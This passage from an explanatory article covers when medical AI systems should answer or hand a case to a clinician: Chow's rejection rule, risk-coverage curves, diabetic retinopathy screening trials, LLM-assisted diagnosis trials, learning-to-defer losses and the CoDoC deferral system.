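Accepting fewer cases usually lowers the risk, so the problem is where to stop.

### Chow's rule

The classic answer dates from 1957 and carries the name of its author, Chow. Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing, and handing a case over costs c, whatever the case. If the model's label has probability p of being right, the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. The model should therefore answer when

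1 − p ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c.

The choice on one X-ray doesn't affect the loss on any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each X-ray also gives the lowest total expected loss. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) uses this argument to prove, for losses in general, that the AI should reject a case when the expected loss of answering is at least c, the loss from rejecting.

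If c = 0.1, the hospital considers ten handovers as bad as one error, and the model answers only if its confidence is at least 0.9. At a confidence of 0.95, answering has an expected loss of 0.05, which is less than c, so the model answers. At 0.8, the expected loss is 0.2, which is more than c, so the model hands the X-ray over.

The general version matters when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 10 and a false alarm still has a loss of 1. If the probability of disease is 0.03, the label "healthy" is 97% likely to be right, but its expected loss is 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, so the model should hand the case over.

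### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

To compare thresholds, researchers sort test cases by the AI's confidence and calculate the error rate among the most confident 20%, the most confident 40% and so on. The table shows these error rates for the 1,000 X-rays in the earlier example, of which the AI labelled 880 correctly. The distribution of its 120 errors across confidence levels is invented.

| Coverage | Accuracy on the last 200 added | Errors so far | Risk | Total cost if c = 0.1 |
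|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | – | 100 |
| 20% | 99% | 2 | 1.0% | 82 |
| 40% | 97% | 8 | 2.0% | 68 |
| 60% | 94% | 20 | 3.3% | 60 |
| 80% | 85% | 50 | 6.3% | 70 |
| 100% | 65% | 120 | 12.0% | 120 |

The total loss is the number of errors plus 0.1 for each X-ray handed over. It is lowest at 60% coverage, which is the coverage Chow's rule gives, because the AI is only 85% accurate on the next 200 X-rays.

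Plotting risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. Its right-hand end is the model's ordinary error rate, here 12%. If the confidence scores contained no information, using them to reject cases would amount to rejecting cases at random, and the curve would be flat at 12%, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains. The smaller the area under the curve, the better the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. But areas from different papers may not be comparable. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling the predictions from five rounds of testing can give a noticeably different area from averaging the five rounds' areas.

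A hospital will use only one point on the curve, so it may learn more from the risk at a fixed coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. The hospital can also set a maximum risk and find the highest coverage that stays within it. In the table, with a 5% limit, the highest coverage is between 60% and 80%.

The curve depends only on the order of the scores. *COVER* (2026), a paper on classifying sleep stages, points out that recalibrating the scores without changing their order leaves the possible sets of accepted cases the same. Chow's threshold, however, needs calibrated scores. If only 80% of the labels with a score of 0.9 are right, the model will keep cases it should hand over. With enough labelled cases, the hospital can avoid this by choosing the threshold from the curve.

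### Confident errors and unfamiliar cases

Raising the threshold removes only the errors the AI made with low confidence. Suppose the AI had misclassified 20 of the 200 X-rays on which its confidence was highest, instead of 2. The risk would then be 10% at 20% coverage and above 6% at every other coverage in the table, so raising the threshold would not bring the risk down to 5%.

A confidence threshold that worked on last year's patients may not work on this year's if the kinds of cases have changed. The change is hard to detect from the scores, because an unfamiliar case can still receive a high one. *CHASE* (2026) notes that a single confidence score also doesn't reveal whether uncertainty comes from ordinary error, an unfamiliar kind of case or missing evidence.

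A model may never abstain, even when it has the option. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested software that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes (diabetic retinopathy), using images taken at ten Danish general practices. The software could return "insufficient image quality", but it never did. Human assessors judged 68 of the images, or 18.6%, too poor to grade. The software found retinopathy in 14 of the 19 images that specialists classed as positive based on their own photographs of the same eyes.

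### What the rule leaves out

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty, c, to every handover, regardless of how accurate the person receiving the case is. Suppose the AI is 88% sure of an X-ray and the radiologist gets such X-rays right 85% of the time. With c = 0.1, the rule hands the X-ray over, which raises the chance of an error from 12% to 15% and uses the radiologist's time. Learning to defer is meant to correct this by also estimating the person's accuracy.

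For a given kind of case, AI-alone mode is best if its expected loss is lower than that of both alternatives once the cost of the person's time is added:

L(AI) < L(person) + t and L(AI) < L(joint) + t′,

where t and t′ are the costs of the person's time per case, measured in errors.

On the ordinary X-rays in the example, the AI's loss is 0.05 and the person's is 0.12, so using the AI is better than deferring to the person, even if the person's time is free. A joint decision that settled 80% of disagreements correctly would reduce the loss to about 0.038, but it would take about 80 readings to avoid one error. If the hospital were unwilling to pay for that many, it would still do better to let the AI decide alone. On the unusual X-rays, the AI's loss is 0.40 and the person's is 0.15, so using the AI would be better than deferring only if one reading cost more than a quarter as much as an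 error.

### Autonomous screening for diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy can cause blindness, but early treatment prevents much of it. In the United States, fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. The AI system IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina in a primary care office and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the images. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine to receive authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

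*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed eyes before took four photographs per patient after four hours of training. If the system rejected the quality, they retook the photographs, using eye drops to widen the pupils if necessary. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three expert readers graded these photographs without seeing the AI's results, and their majority grade served as the correct answer.

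The system had to detect "more than mild" disease, the level at which a patient should see an eye specialist. These were the results for the 852 participants with a complete expert grading:

| AI's output | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Insufficient image quality | 10 | 23 |

The system answered for 819 of the 852 (96.1%). It selected cases by the quality of the photographs, not by its confidence in the diagnosis. In the main analysis, it detected 87.2% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity). It cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease (its specificity), after a correction for the researchers' deliberate recruitment of some high-risk patients. These figures exceeded the targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the statistical test only had to rule out true values as low as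 75% and 77.5%, and the true sensitivity could plausibly have been as low as 82%. If the AI had been wrong about all 40 participants who lacked an expert grading, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

A patient with a positive result sees a specialist, who can correct a false alarm. Nobody checks a negative result, so the most worrying errors are the 25 missed cases among the 581 patients the system cleared (4.3%). Most of these cases were not urgent. The system missed only 1 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Under the guidelines, cleared patients should also return every year, which gives the system another chance to detect disease it missed.

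IDx, the manufacturer, funded the trial, but an outside contractor kept the software locked and prevented the company from accessing the results. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which eye doctors detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Those doctors examined different patients, so the trial doesn't show that the system outperforms them.

### What later studies found

*Diagnostic Accuracy of IDX-DR for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (Agarwal, Bushi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 13 studies with 13,233 participants and found that IDX-DR had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 91%. The results behind these averages differ widely, partly because measured accuracy depends on which grading standard is treated as correct. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which the system's sensitivity was 91% under one grading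 standard and 68% under another.

The kind of cases an AI receives can change, as it did at a Swiss eye hospital. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (Riotto, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,350 patients there whom specialists had already examined and found to be at low risk. The system rejected the photographs of 209 of them, or 15%. It cleared 795 others, and two specialists agreed with it every time. But of the 102 patients it graded as having moderate or severe disease, only 4 did, whereas in the American trial 173 of 238 positive results were correct.

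The system's false alarm rate was similar in both places. By the Swiss counts, it wrongly gave these grades to 98 of 1,137 patients (8.6%), compared with 10.5% in the American trial. But Lausanne had far fewer sick patients to find, so positive results there needed a specialist's check much more, while negative results were at least as safe.

Performance also varies from product to product. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compared eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits in London. IDx-DR's maker was invited but didn't take part. The most sensitive system found 98.7% of the cases that needed referral but also flagged 69.5% of those that didn't. Another found 84.2% of the cases that needed referral and flagged 13.5% of those that didn't. If people graded only the flagged visits,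 they would have between 26% and 77% fewer visits to grade, depending on the system. Every system caught at least 95.8% of cases of the most dangerous form of the disease.

These comparisons assume that a person would otherwise examine the patient, which often isn't true. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye exam during their clinic visit or to a referral with extra education. All 81 in the AI group had their eyes examined, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group (22%). Of the 25 whom the AI flagged, 16 then saw a specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this 64% with the 22%, but the 25 flagged patients already knew they had a positive result, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

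Patients who screen positive still have to see a specialist. Galindez, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, found that 29.8% of the patients who screened positive at a New Orleans hospital missed their specialist appointment. Multiplying the trial's sensitivity by the 70.2% who attended suggests that about 61% of sick patients would reach a specialist, although the two figures come from different populations. Even a perfect eye doctor would find only half of the sick patients if the other half never came, so an AI can be the better choice even if it is less accurate than a specialist.

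Cost is another reason to let the AI decide. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports that AI screening cost about 52% less per diagnosed case than referral, mostly because patients and their carers lost less time and money.

### Language models alone and doctors who use them

Recent trials have tested the second half of the condition, whether a joint decision beats the AI alone, on much broader diagnostic problems. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors diagnosed difficult kidney cases from written descriptions. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors alone were right 37.2% of the time, doctors who saw suggestions from GPT-5 were right 57.5% of the time, and GPT-5 alone was right 77.1%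 of the time.

The doctors lost most of the potential gain by keeping their own wrong answers. When a doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the doctor switched to a correct answer in only 85 of 178 cases. Wrong suggestions did little damage, turning only 1 of 69 correct first answers into a wrong one.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues report a closer result in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the doctor's and commented on the differences. Seventy doctors worked through written cases and scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87%, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors spent between 10 and 12 minutes on each case with the AI, without measurably improving on the AI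 alone.

The AI isn't always more accurate than doctors. In a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model with European approval for medical use, 82 doctors diagnosed three rheumatic diseases. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), they gave the right diagnosis first in 35.0% of cases without the model and 33.3% with it, and the model alone also scored 33.3%. Doctors who used it were faster, taking 94 seconds per case instead of 206. With only three diseases, a different selection could easily have changed which scored highest.

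Other results compare AI with doctors who don't use it. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed doctors, including on real emergency department cases. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, but International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) adds that this was in a controlled simulation. These results support letting the AI decide alone over deferring to a doctor, but they don't test joint decisions.

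For the written kidney cases, AI-alone mode meets both conditions by a wide margin. This is weaker support for using it in a clinic, because someone had already collected the relevant facts and the doctors could not examine the patient or ask more questions. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a review in which language models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic or the clinicians were experienced.

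### Should a person check anyway?

Even where the AI is more accurate, accountability is one reason to keep a person involved, since a patient harmed by a wrong label needs somebody to answer for it. For autonomous retinal screening, the manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

Another problem is *drift*, a gradual change in the patients or the equipment that makes a model less accurate. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* argues that removing the clinician increases the number of patients screened but ends the continual feedback that could reveal drift.

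A person may also notice rare or unexpected problems. In the American trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system gave 6 of them a negative result. The system wasn't designed to look for glaucoma, but an eye doctor might have noticed the enlarged cups.

A reviewer who can't reliably spot the AI's errors adds cost without adding safety. Suppose a hospital's AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer catches 4 of them but also overturns 1% of the 990 correct answers. Together they make about 16 errors, and the hospital has paid for 1,000 reviews. The more accurate the AI is, the fewer correct answers a reviewer can overturn before the review adds more errors than it removes. This is a realistic danger, because the kidney doctors and knee radiologists in the previous section both rejected too many correct answers.

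A manufacturer or hospital can accept responsibility for an AI system as a whole, and an audit can detect drift, without a person reviewing every case. In the London screening programme, a second human grader already checks 10% of the visits that the first one clears. The programme could do the same with an AI's negative results, preferably without showing the grader what the AI had decided.

Audits are much worse at finding rare failures. If a failure affects one case in 10,000, an audit of 1,000 random cases has only about a 10% chance of including one. Having a person review every case could add safety here, but only if the reviewer looks for more than the AI does. The Danish specialists, who also measured vision and eye pressure, recorded findings unrelated to retinopathy in 96 of 183 patients. A reviewer who only confirmed or rejected the software's retinopathy result would have had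 little reason to look for them.

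## When the AI should hand the case to a person

Learning to defer takes the person's accuracy into account. It trains a *classifier*, which chooses a label, and a *rejector*, which decides whether the classifier or the person should label the case. Both learn from past cases that include the correct answer and the person's label.

### The system loss and the ideal rule

The classifier and the rejector share one measure of success, the *system loss*. It counts the classifier's errors on the cases the system keeps and the person's errors on the cases it defers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write it in this form:

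L(f, r) = E[ 1{f(X) ≠ Y} × 1{r(X) = 0} + 1{M ≠ Y} × 1{r(X) = 1} ]

Here f(X) is the classifier's label, M is the person's label and Y is the correct answer. The rejector's output r(X) is 1 if the system defers the case to the person and 0 if the AI keeps it. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. In the X-ray example, the AI made 40 errors on the 800 X-rays it kept and the person made 30 on the 200 deferred ones, so the system loss was 70/1,000 = 0.07.

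Each case adds its own term to the loss, so the best rule follows from looking at a single case, x. If the system keeps x, the classifier should choose the most probable label, and the chance of an error is 1 − max P(Y = y | x), where the maximum runs over the possible labels y. If the system defers x, the chance of an error is 1 − P(M = Y | x). Deferral is therefore better when

P(M = Y | x) > max P(Y = y | x).

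The system should defer to the person when the person's chance of being right on this case is higher than the probability of the most likely label. If we count the person's time on each case as equivalent to t errors, the person's chance has to be higher by at least t.

The rule requires only an estimate of how often the person is right on cases that look like this one to the AI, not the facts that only the person knows, such as the patient's history.

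### A case that is hard for both

The table compares the ideal rule with a plain confidence threshold of 0.9 on four skin lesions, using invented probabilities.

| Lesion | AI's chance of being right | Doctor's chance of being right | Threshold of 0.9 | Ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 0.97 | 0.95 | AI | AI |
| Rare lesion the doctor knows well | 0.70 | 0.92 | Doctor | Doctor |
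| Melanoma without pigment | 0.60 | 0.50 | Doctor | AI |
| Lesion with a revealing history | 0.92 | 0.98 | AI | Doctor |

The third lesion is an example from Madras and colleagues. A model may be bad at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, but if the doctor is even worse, handing these cases to the doctor only adds errors. Whether the model or the doctor decides such a case alone, the chance of a mistake is at least 40%, and only a joint decision could reduce it. The fourth lesion shows the opposite problem, because the threshold leaves the model with a case that the doctor would handle better.

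The difference matters even more when human time is short. If the doctor can look at only one of the four lesions, a system that defers its least confident case would hand the melanoma to the doctor and lose 0.10 in expected accuracy. Deferring the rare lesion, where the doctor's chance of being right exceeds the AI's by the most, would gain 0.22.

Madras and colleagues also prove that learning to defer reduces to Chow's rule with a suitable threshold if the person's expected loss is the same on every case. Learning to defer can therefore improve on Chow's rule only if the person is better on some kinds of case than on others and the model can learn which from the training data.

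### Training with a mixture of two losses

The ideal rule uses probabilities that nobody knows, so a system has to learn to approximate it. Madras and colleagues let the rejector output a probability of deferral, π, instead of a firm yes or no. During training, the loss on each case is a mixture:

(1 − π) × (classifier's loss) + π × (person's loss).

If the person's loss is lower than the AI's on some kind of case, raising π for those cases lowers the total loss, so training raises π. After training, the system defers to the person whenever π is above 0.5.

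Madras and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets, but with simulated people. One, COMPAS, concerns whether criminal defendants reoffend. The simulated person was a second classifier that also knew whether the defendant had reoffended violently, which reveals the answer in some cases. It erred on 24% of cases, compared with 29% for a classifier without that information. In one scenario, the researchers made the simulated person less reliable by flipping its answers with 30% probability for defendants below the average age. The system then deferred fewer of those defendants' cases to the simulated person, and the best versions were more accurate than either the simulated person or the classifier alone. The method can therefore find a planted weakness, although real people's weaknesses may be less regular.

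Mozannar and Sontag found that the mixture can fail badly with a powerful classifier. When they tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the system never learned to defer to the person. A large neural network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, so its training loss falls towards zero while the person's loss stays the same. Training then favours letting the network decide every case.

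### Deferral as an extra label

The system loss is hard to minimise directly because it counts whole errors. A tiny change to the model usually changes no label and leaves the loss exactly as it was, so the loss can't be used to work out which small changes would improve the model. Researchers instead minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute. A surrogate is *consistent* if the functions that minimise it also minimise the system loss, provided that training can choose from all possible functions.

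Mozannar and Sontag built a consistent surrogate by treating "defer" as one more label. For an X-ray, the network gives scores to "healthy", "diseased" and "defer" that add up to 1, and the system takes the option with the highest score. The loss on one case is

−log s(Y) − 1{M = Y} × log s(defer),

where s(Y) is the score of the correct label. The first term rewards a high score for the correct label. The second applies only when the person was right, and rewards a high score for deferring.

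To see why this produces the ideal rule, consider many X-rays that look alike to the network. Suppose 60% of them are diseased and the person is right on 80%. The average loss is then

−0.6 × log s(diseased) − 0.4 × log s(healthy) − 0.8 × log s(defer).

Since the scores must add up to 1, this is lowest when each score is proportional to its weight. The weights sum to 1.8, so the scores are 0.33 for "diseased", 0.22 for "healthy" and 0.44 for "defer", and the system defers. If the person were right on only 50% of these X-rays, the weights would sum to 1.5, the scores would be 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the system would answer "diseased". The system defers exactly when the person's chance of being right exceeds the probability of the most likely label.

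The person's chance of being right is the score for "defer" divided by one minus that score, so a score of 0.44 means a chance of about 0.8 (0.44/0.56). An imperfectly trained network may give "defer" a score of 0.6, which would mean an impossible 150% chance. Hospitals shouldn't show these scores to anybody as probabilities.

In their most realistic image test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average volunteer by drawing from about 50 real people's labels for each photograph. The volunteer alone was right 95.2% of the time. The researchers used the volunteer's labels for only 5,000 training photographs, and trained a model to predict whether the volunteer would err on the other 50,000. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, and its AI classified 52% of the photographs without the volunteer. A simpler method trains separate models to predict how accurate the AI and the person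 will be, then follows whichever is predicted to be more accurate. Its AI classified 79% of the photographs, but the system was right only 95.1% of the time, about the same as the volunteer alone.

### Training the classifier and rejector together or in stages

The simpler method is an example of *staged training*, which first trains the most accurate classifier possible and then trains a rejector to suit it. *Joint training* trains both at once, so that the classifier can specialize in the cases it will decide itself.

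Suppose patients fall into two groups, and a person diagnoses everyone in the larger group correctly. The classifier can only separate sick from healthy with a straight line, and no single line works for both groups. Staged training would fit one line to both groups, which may work poorly for each. Joint training could fit the line to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person. Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 problems of roughly this kind. Joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than staged training, but only when they changed their loss so that the classifier ignored cases the person got right. With the original loss, joint training did no better.

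Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, worked out how much staged training can lose. They measure the flexibility of a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines on a plane it is 3. If d is the VC dimension of the classifiers and e that of the rejectors, the worst-case gap in error between staged and joint training, for the best choice of model classes with those dimensions, satisfies

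1 / (d + 1) ≤ gap ≤ e / d.

The gap lies between 9 and 20 percentage points when d = 10 and e = 2, but is at most 0.2 points when d = 1,000. A very flexible classifier has less need to specialise, because it can do well on the cases it keeps without doing worse on the others. The bounds describe the worst possible data, but in an experiment with CIFAR-10 the advantage of joint training also shrank as the classifier grew.

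Staged training also needs the person's labels only for the rejector, so the classifier can learn from every case with a known answer. Joint training needs the person's labels throughout. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, staged training was more accurate than joint training when fewer than half of the photographs had a label from the simulated person. Staged training therefore looks like the better choice for a hospital with a large modern model and few labels from its own radiologists.

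### Why the exact solution is hard to find

*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) showed that joint training can be hard even when the classifier and the rejector are both linear, meaning that each divides the cases with a straight boundary. Even if some pair of boundaries gives a system with no errors, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problem that most experts believe to be different, are the same.

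The proof assumes that the person always answers "healthy". The system then outputs "diseased" only for cases on the "keep" side of one boundary and the "diseased" side of the other. Finding the right pair of boundaries is therefore the same as learning the overlap of two half-spaces, which earlier researchers had proved hard. By contrast, a single boundary that perfectly separates sick from healthy is easy to find when one exists.

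Hard in the worst case doesn't mean impossible on a moderate dataset. Mozannar and colleagues rewrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a form that commercial software can solve exactly. For each training case i, let r_i be 1 if the system defers it, t_i be 1 if the classifier is wrong and e_i be 1 if the person is wrong. The program minimises

the sum of φ_i + r_i × e_i, subject to φ_i ≥ t_i − r_i and φ_i ≥ 0.

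The variable φ_i is the classifier's error after allowing for deferral. It equals t_i if the system keeps the case and 0 if it defers. Further constraints tie r_i and t_i to the two boundaries. The hospital can also add its own constraints, such as a maximum share of deferred cases or equal error rates for two groups of patients. But every training case adds two yes-or-no variables, so the program becomes too slow for large datasets.

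For larger problems, they proposed another surrogate loss:

−2 × log( s(Y) + 1{M = Y} × s(defer) ).

When the person is right, the new loss is low if the network either gives the correct label or defers. Suppose it gives "defer" a score of 0.98 and the correct label a score of 0.01. The earlier loss is about 4.6, mostly because the correct label's score is low, even though the system defers to a person who is right. The new loss is only 0.02. If the available models include a pair with no errors, minimising the new loss finds it, which the earlier loss doesn't guarantee. But Mozannar and colleagues couldn't establish whether the new loss is also consistent in the older sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) searches for a loss with both properties.

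### How much better training helps with real people

Mozannar and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison of these methods. The table gives the whole system's accuracy, in percent, on some of their tasks. The person is simulated in the first two rows, and the other rows use labels from real people.

| Task | Confidence threshold | Staged training | Mixture loss (2017) | Extra-label loss (2020) | New loss (2023) |
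|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with a perfect pair | 88.2 | 91.8 | 99.2 | 89.1 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10, person perfect on 5 classes | 74.7 | 62.1 | 55.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Reoffending | 67.8 | 67.7 | 66.3 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| Hate speech | 92.6 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 92.4 |
| Distorted photographs | 80.9 | 79.2 | 76.1 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
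| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 89.9 | 90.5 | 89.4 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

The new loss beats the confidence threshold by 5 to 10 percentage points with simulated people, but most of that advantage disappears with real people. On the nine tasks with human labels, the threshold did better on five and the new loss on four, and their average accuracy was practically the same. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying staged training first because it often outperforms a plain threshold, but it did so on only three of these nine tasks.

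The theorem by Madras and colleagues suggests an explanation. A rejector can easily learn the strengths and weaknesses of a simulated person who is perfect on five classes and guesses on the rest. Real people's accuracy probably varies less from one kind of case to another, or varies in ways that a few thousand labels don't reveal, so the ideal rule is close to a threshold. A hospital should therefore check that its radiologists' accuracy varies predictably before paying for anything more complicated than a threshold.

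### Several experts and missing labels

The ideal rule extends easily to several experts. The system compares the probability that its best label is correct with each expert's chance of being right on the case, and chooses the highest. The extra-label loss can also be extended by adding one "defer" option per expert, but each option lowers the scores of the real labels. With ten experts who are each right 90% of the time, the weights sum to 1 + 10 × 0.9 = 10, so even a label that is certainly correct gets a score of only 0.1. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) looks for alternatives to losses that add these options.

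Other recent work relaxes the assumption that the same experts are always available and have labelled every case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies systems that keep learning as cases arrive and the available experts change. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025) addresses missing expert labels and how to distribute work among experts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds advice that depends on the expert. If that advice includes the model's output, the decision is joint rather than deferred.

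### CoDoC: deferral with a locked AI

Hospitals often can't retrain the AI they buy, because of regulation or the manufacturer's rights, which rules out joint training. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a staged system for this situation. CoDoC needs only past cases with the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the correct answer for each.

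From these cases, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, separately for sick and healthy patients. It smooths the estimates because a small dataset may contain few patients near a given score. The hospital chooses a weight that sets the balance between finding more disease and raising fewer false alarms. CoDoC then defers to the clinicians in the score ranges where they have the advantage, and they read those images without seeing the AI's output. This is the ideal rule restricted to using only the score, so two images with the same score are always handled the same way, however different they look.

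The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened in England, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months. In British screening, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The other tests used American mammograms and chest X-rays from Bangladesh. Each entry in the table gives sensitivity and then specificity, in percent. Where CoDoC has two results, the first comes from a setting that favours sensitivity and the second from one that favours specificity.

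| Test | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, deferring to one reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 72.6 / 91.8 or 64.4 / 96.5 |
| UK, deferring to double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 95.1 or 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US, population new to the AI | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 56.9 / 87.5 or 50.0 / 91.2 |
| US, a different AI | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Tuberculosis, third AI | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
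| Tuberculosis, fifth AI | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

CoDoC performed best when it deferred to double reading. At the setting that favours specificity, it found about as many cancers as double reading of every mammogram, raised fewer false alarms and cut readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's summary reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, but the specificities in the table imply a fall from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, which is closer to 20%.

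The claim for deferring to one reader is weaker. Dvijotham and colleagues write that this arrangement was more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of one reader's workload. But at that setting it found 64.4% of the 414 cancers, about 13 fewer than double reading, which found 67.6%. In their statistical tests, they counted a sensitivity as "non-inferior" if it was less than 5 percentage points worse, which would allow about 20 more missed cancers. A screening programme may not want to miss more cancers in exchange for fewer false alarms.

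The American test with a different AI shows a large gain in specificity, but it included only about 30 women with cancer, so one missed cancer would change the sensitivity by about 3 points. The test on a new population, with 174 cancers, is better evidence. The AI was less accurate there, but after the researchers tuned CoDoC on local cases, CoDoC still beat both the AI and the radiologists.

The tuberculosis test involved 23,954 people in Dhaka, where an X-ray helps to decide who needs a laboratory test. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial AI systems, and it gave a clear improvement with only three. For the two strongest, they checked whether any rule based on the confidence score could have helped. Even when they allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral and let CoDoC train on the test cases, the best possible result was very close to that of the AI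 alone. A rejector that examines the image, rather than only the score, might have found cases where the radiologists were better.

All these results come from stored readings. Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, calls the medical settings hypothetical. The clinicians had read the images during their normal work, and no AI had chosen which images they saw. Under CoDoC, they would see fewer images and know that an AI had been unsure about each one, which might change how they read them.

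### What the person hears about the handover

Bondi and colleagues measured this kind of change in a wildlife experiment. Participants had all heard beforehand that an AI would defer some photographs, but a notice on the deferred ones still raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%.

That difference can reverse the ideal decision. Suppose the AI is 60% sure of a photograph and the person's accuracy on it matches the group average. Without a message, the person is less likely to be right than the AI, so the system should let the AI classify the photograph. With the notice, the person is more likely to be right, so the system should defer to them. The ideal rule therefore uses the person's accuracy with the message they will actually see, and labels collected before the AI was introduced may give the wrong value.

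Whether a deferral message helps or hurts may depend on the task. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians treating respiratory failure seemed to do worse after receiving one. A hospital could find out how its own staff respond by running the system for a trial period and retraining the rejector on their answers to deferred cases.

### Objections from practice

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that few organisations can meet the requirements of learning to defer. Their running example is fraud detection in online shopping, where a model handles thousands of purchases a day and analysts review perhaps 5% of them.

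Their first objection is that training requires a human label for every case. Analysts see only the purchases that were difficult for the model, so nobody knows how they would have judged the rest. Mozannar and Sontag propose predicting the missing labels from the available ones, which works if the labelled cases are a random sample, but here they are the hardest ones. The problem recurs with every update, because analysts don't label the cases the new system decides alone.

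This objection is serious for joint training but much less so for staged training. CoDoC needs human decisions only for its tuning set, and Dvijotham and colleagues report improvements over both the AI and the clinicians at a new hospital with as few as 40 local cases. Charusaie and colleagues suggest an algorithm that keeps several candidate models of the person's mistakes and requests labels for cases where the models' predictions differ. In theory, the number of human labels grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, but the proof assumes that one of the candidates predicts the person's mistakes perfectly.

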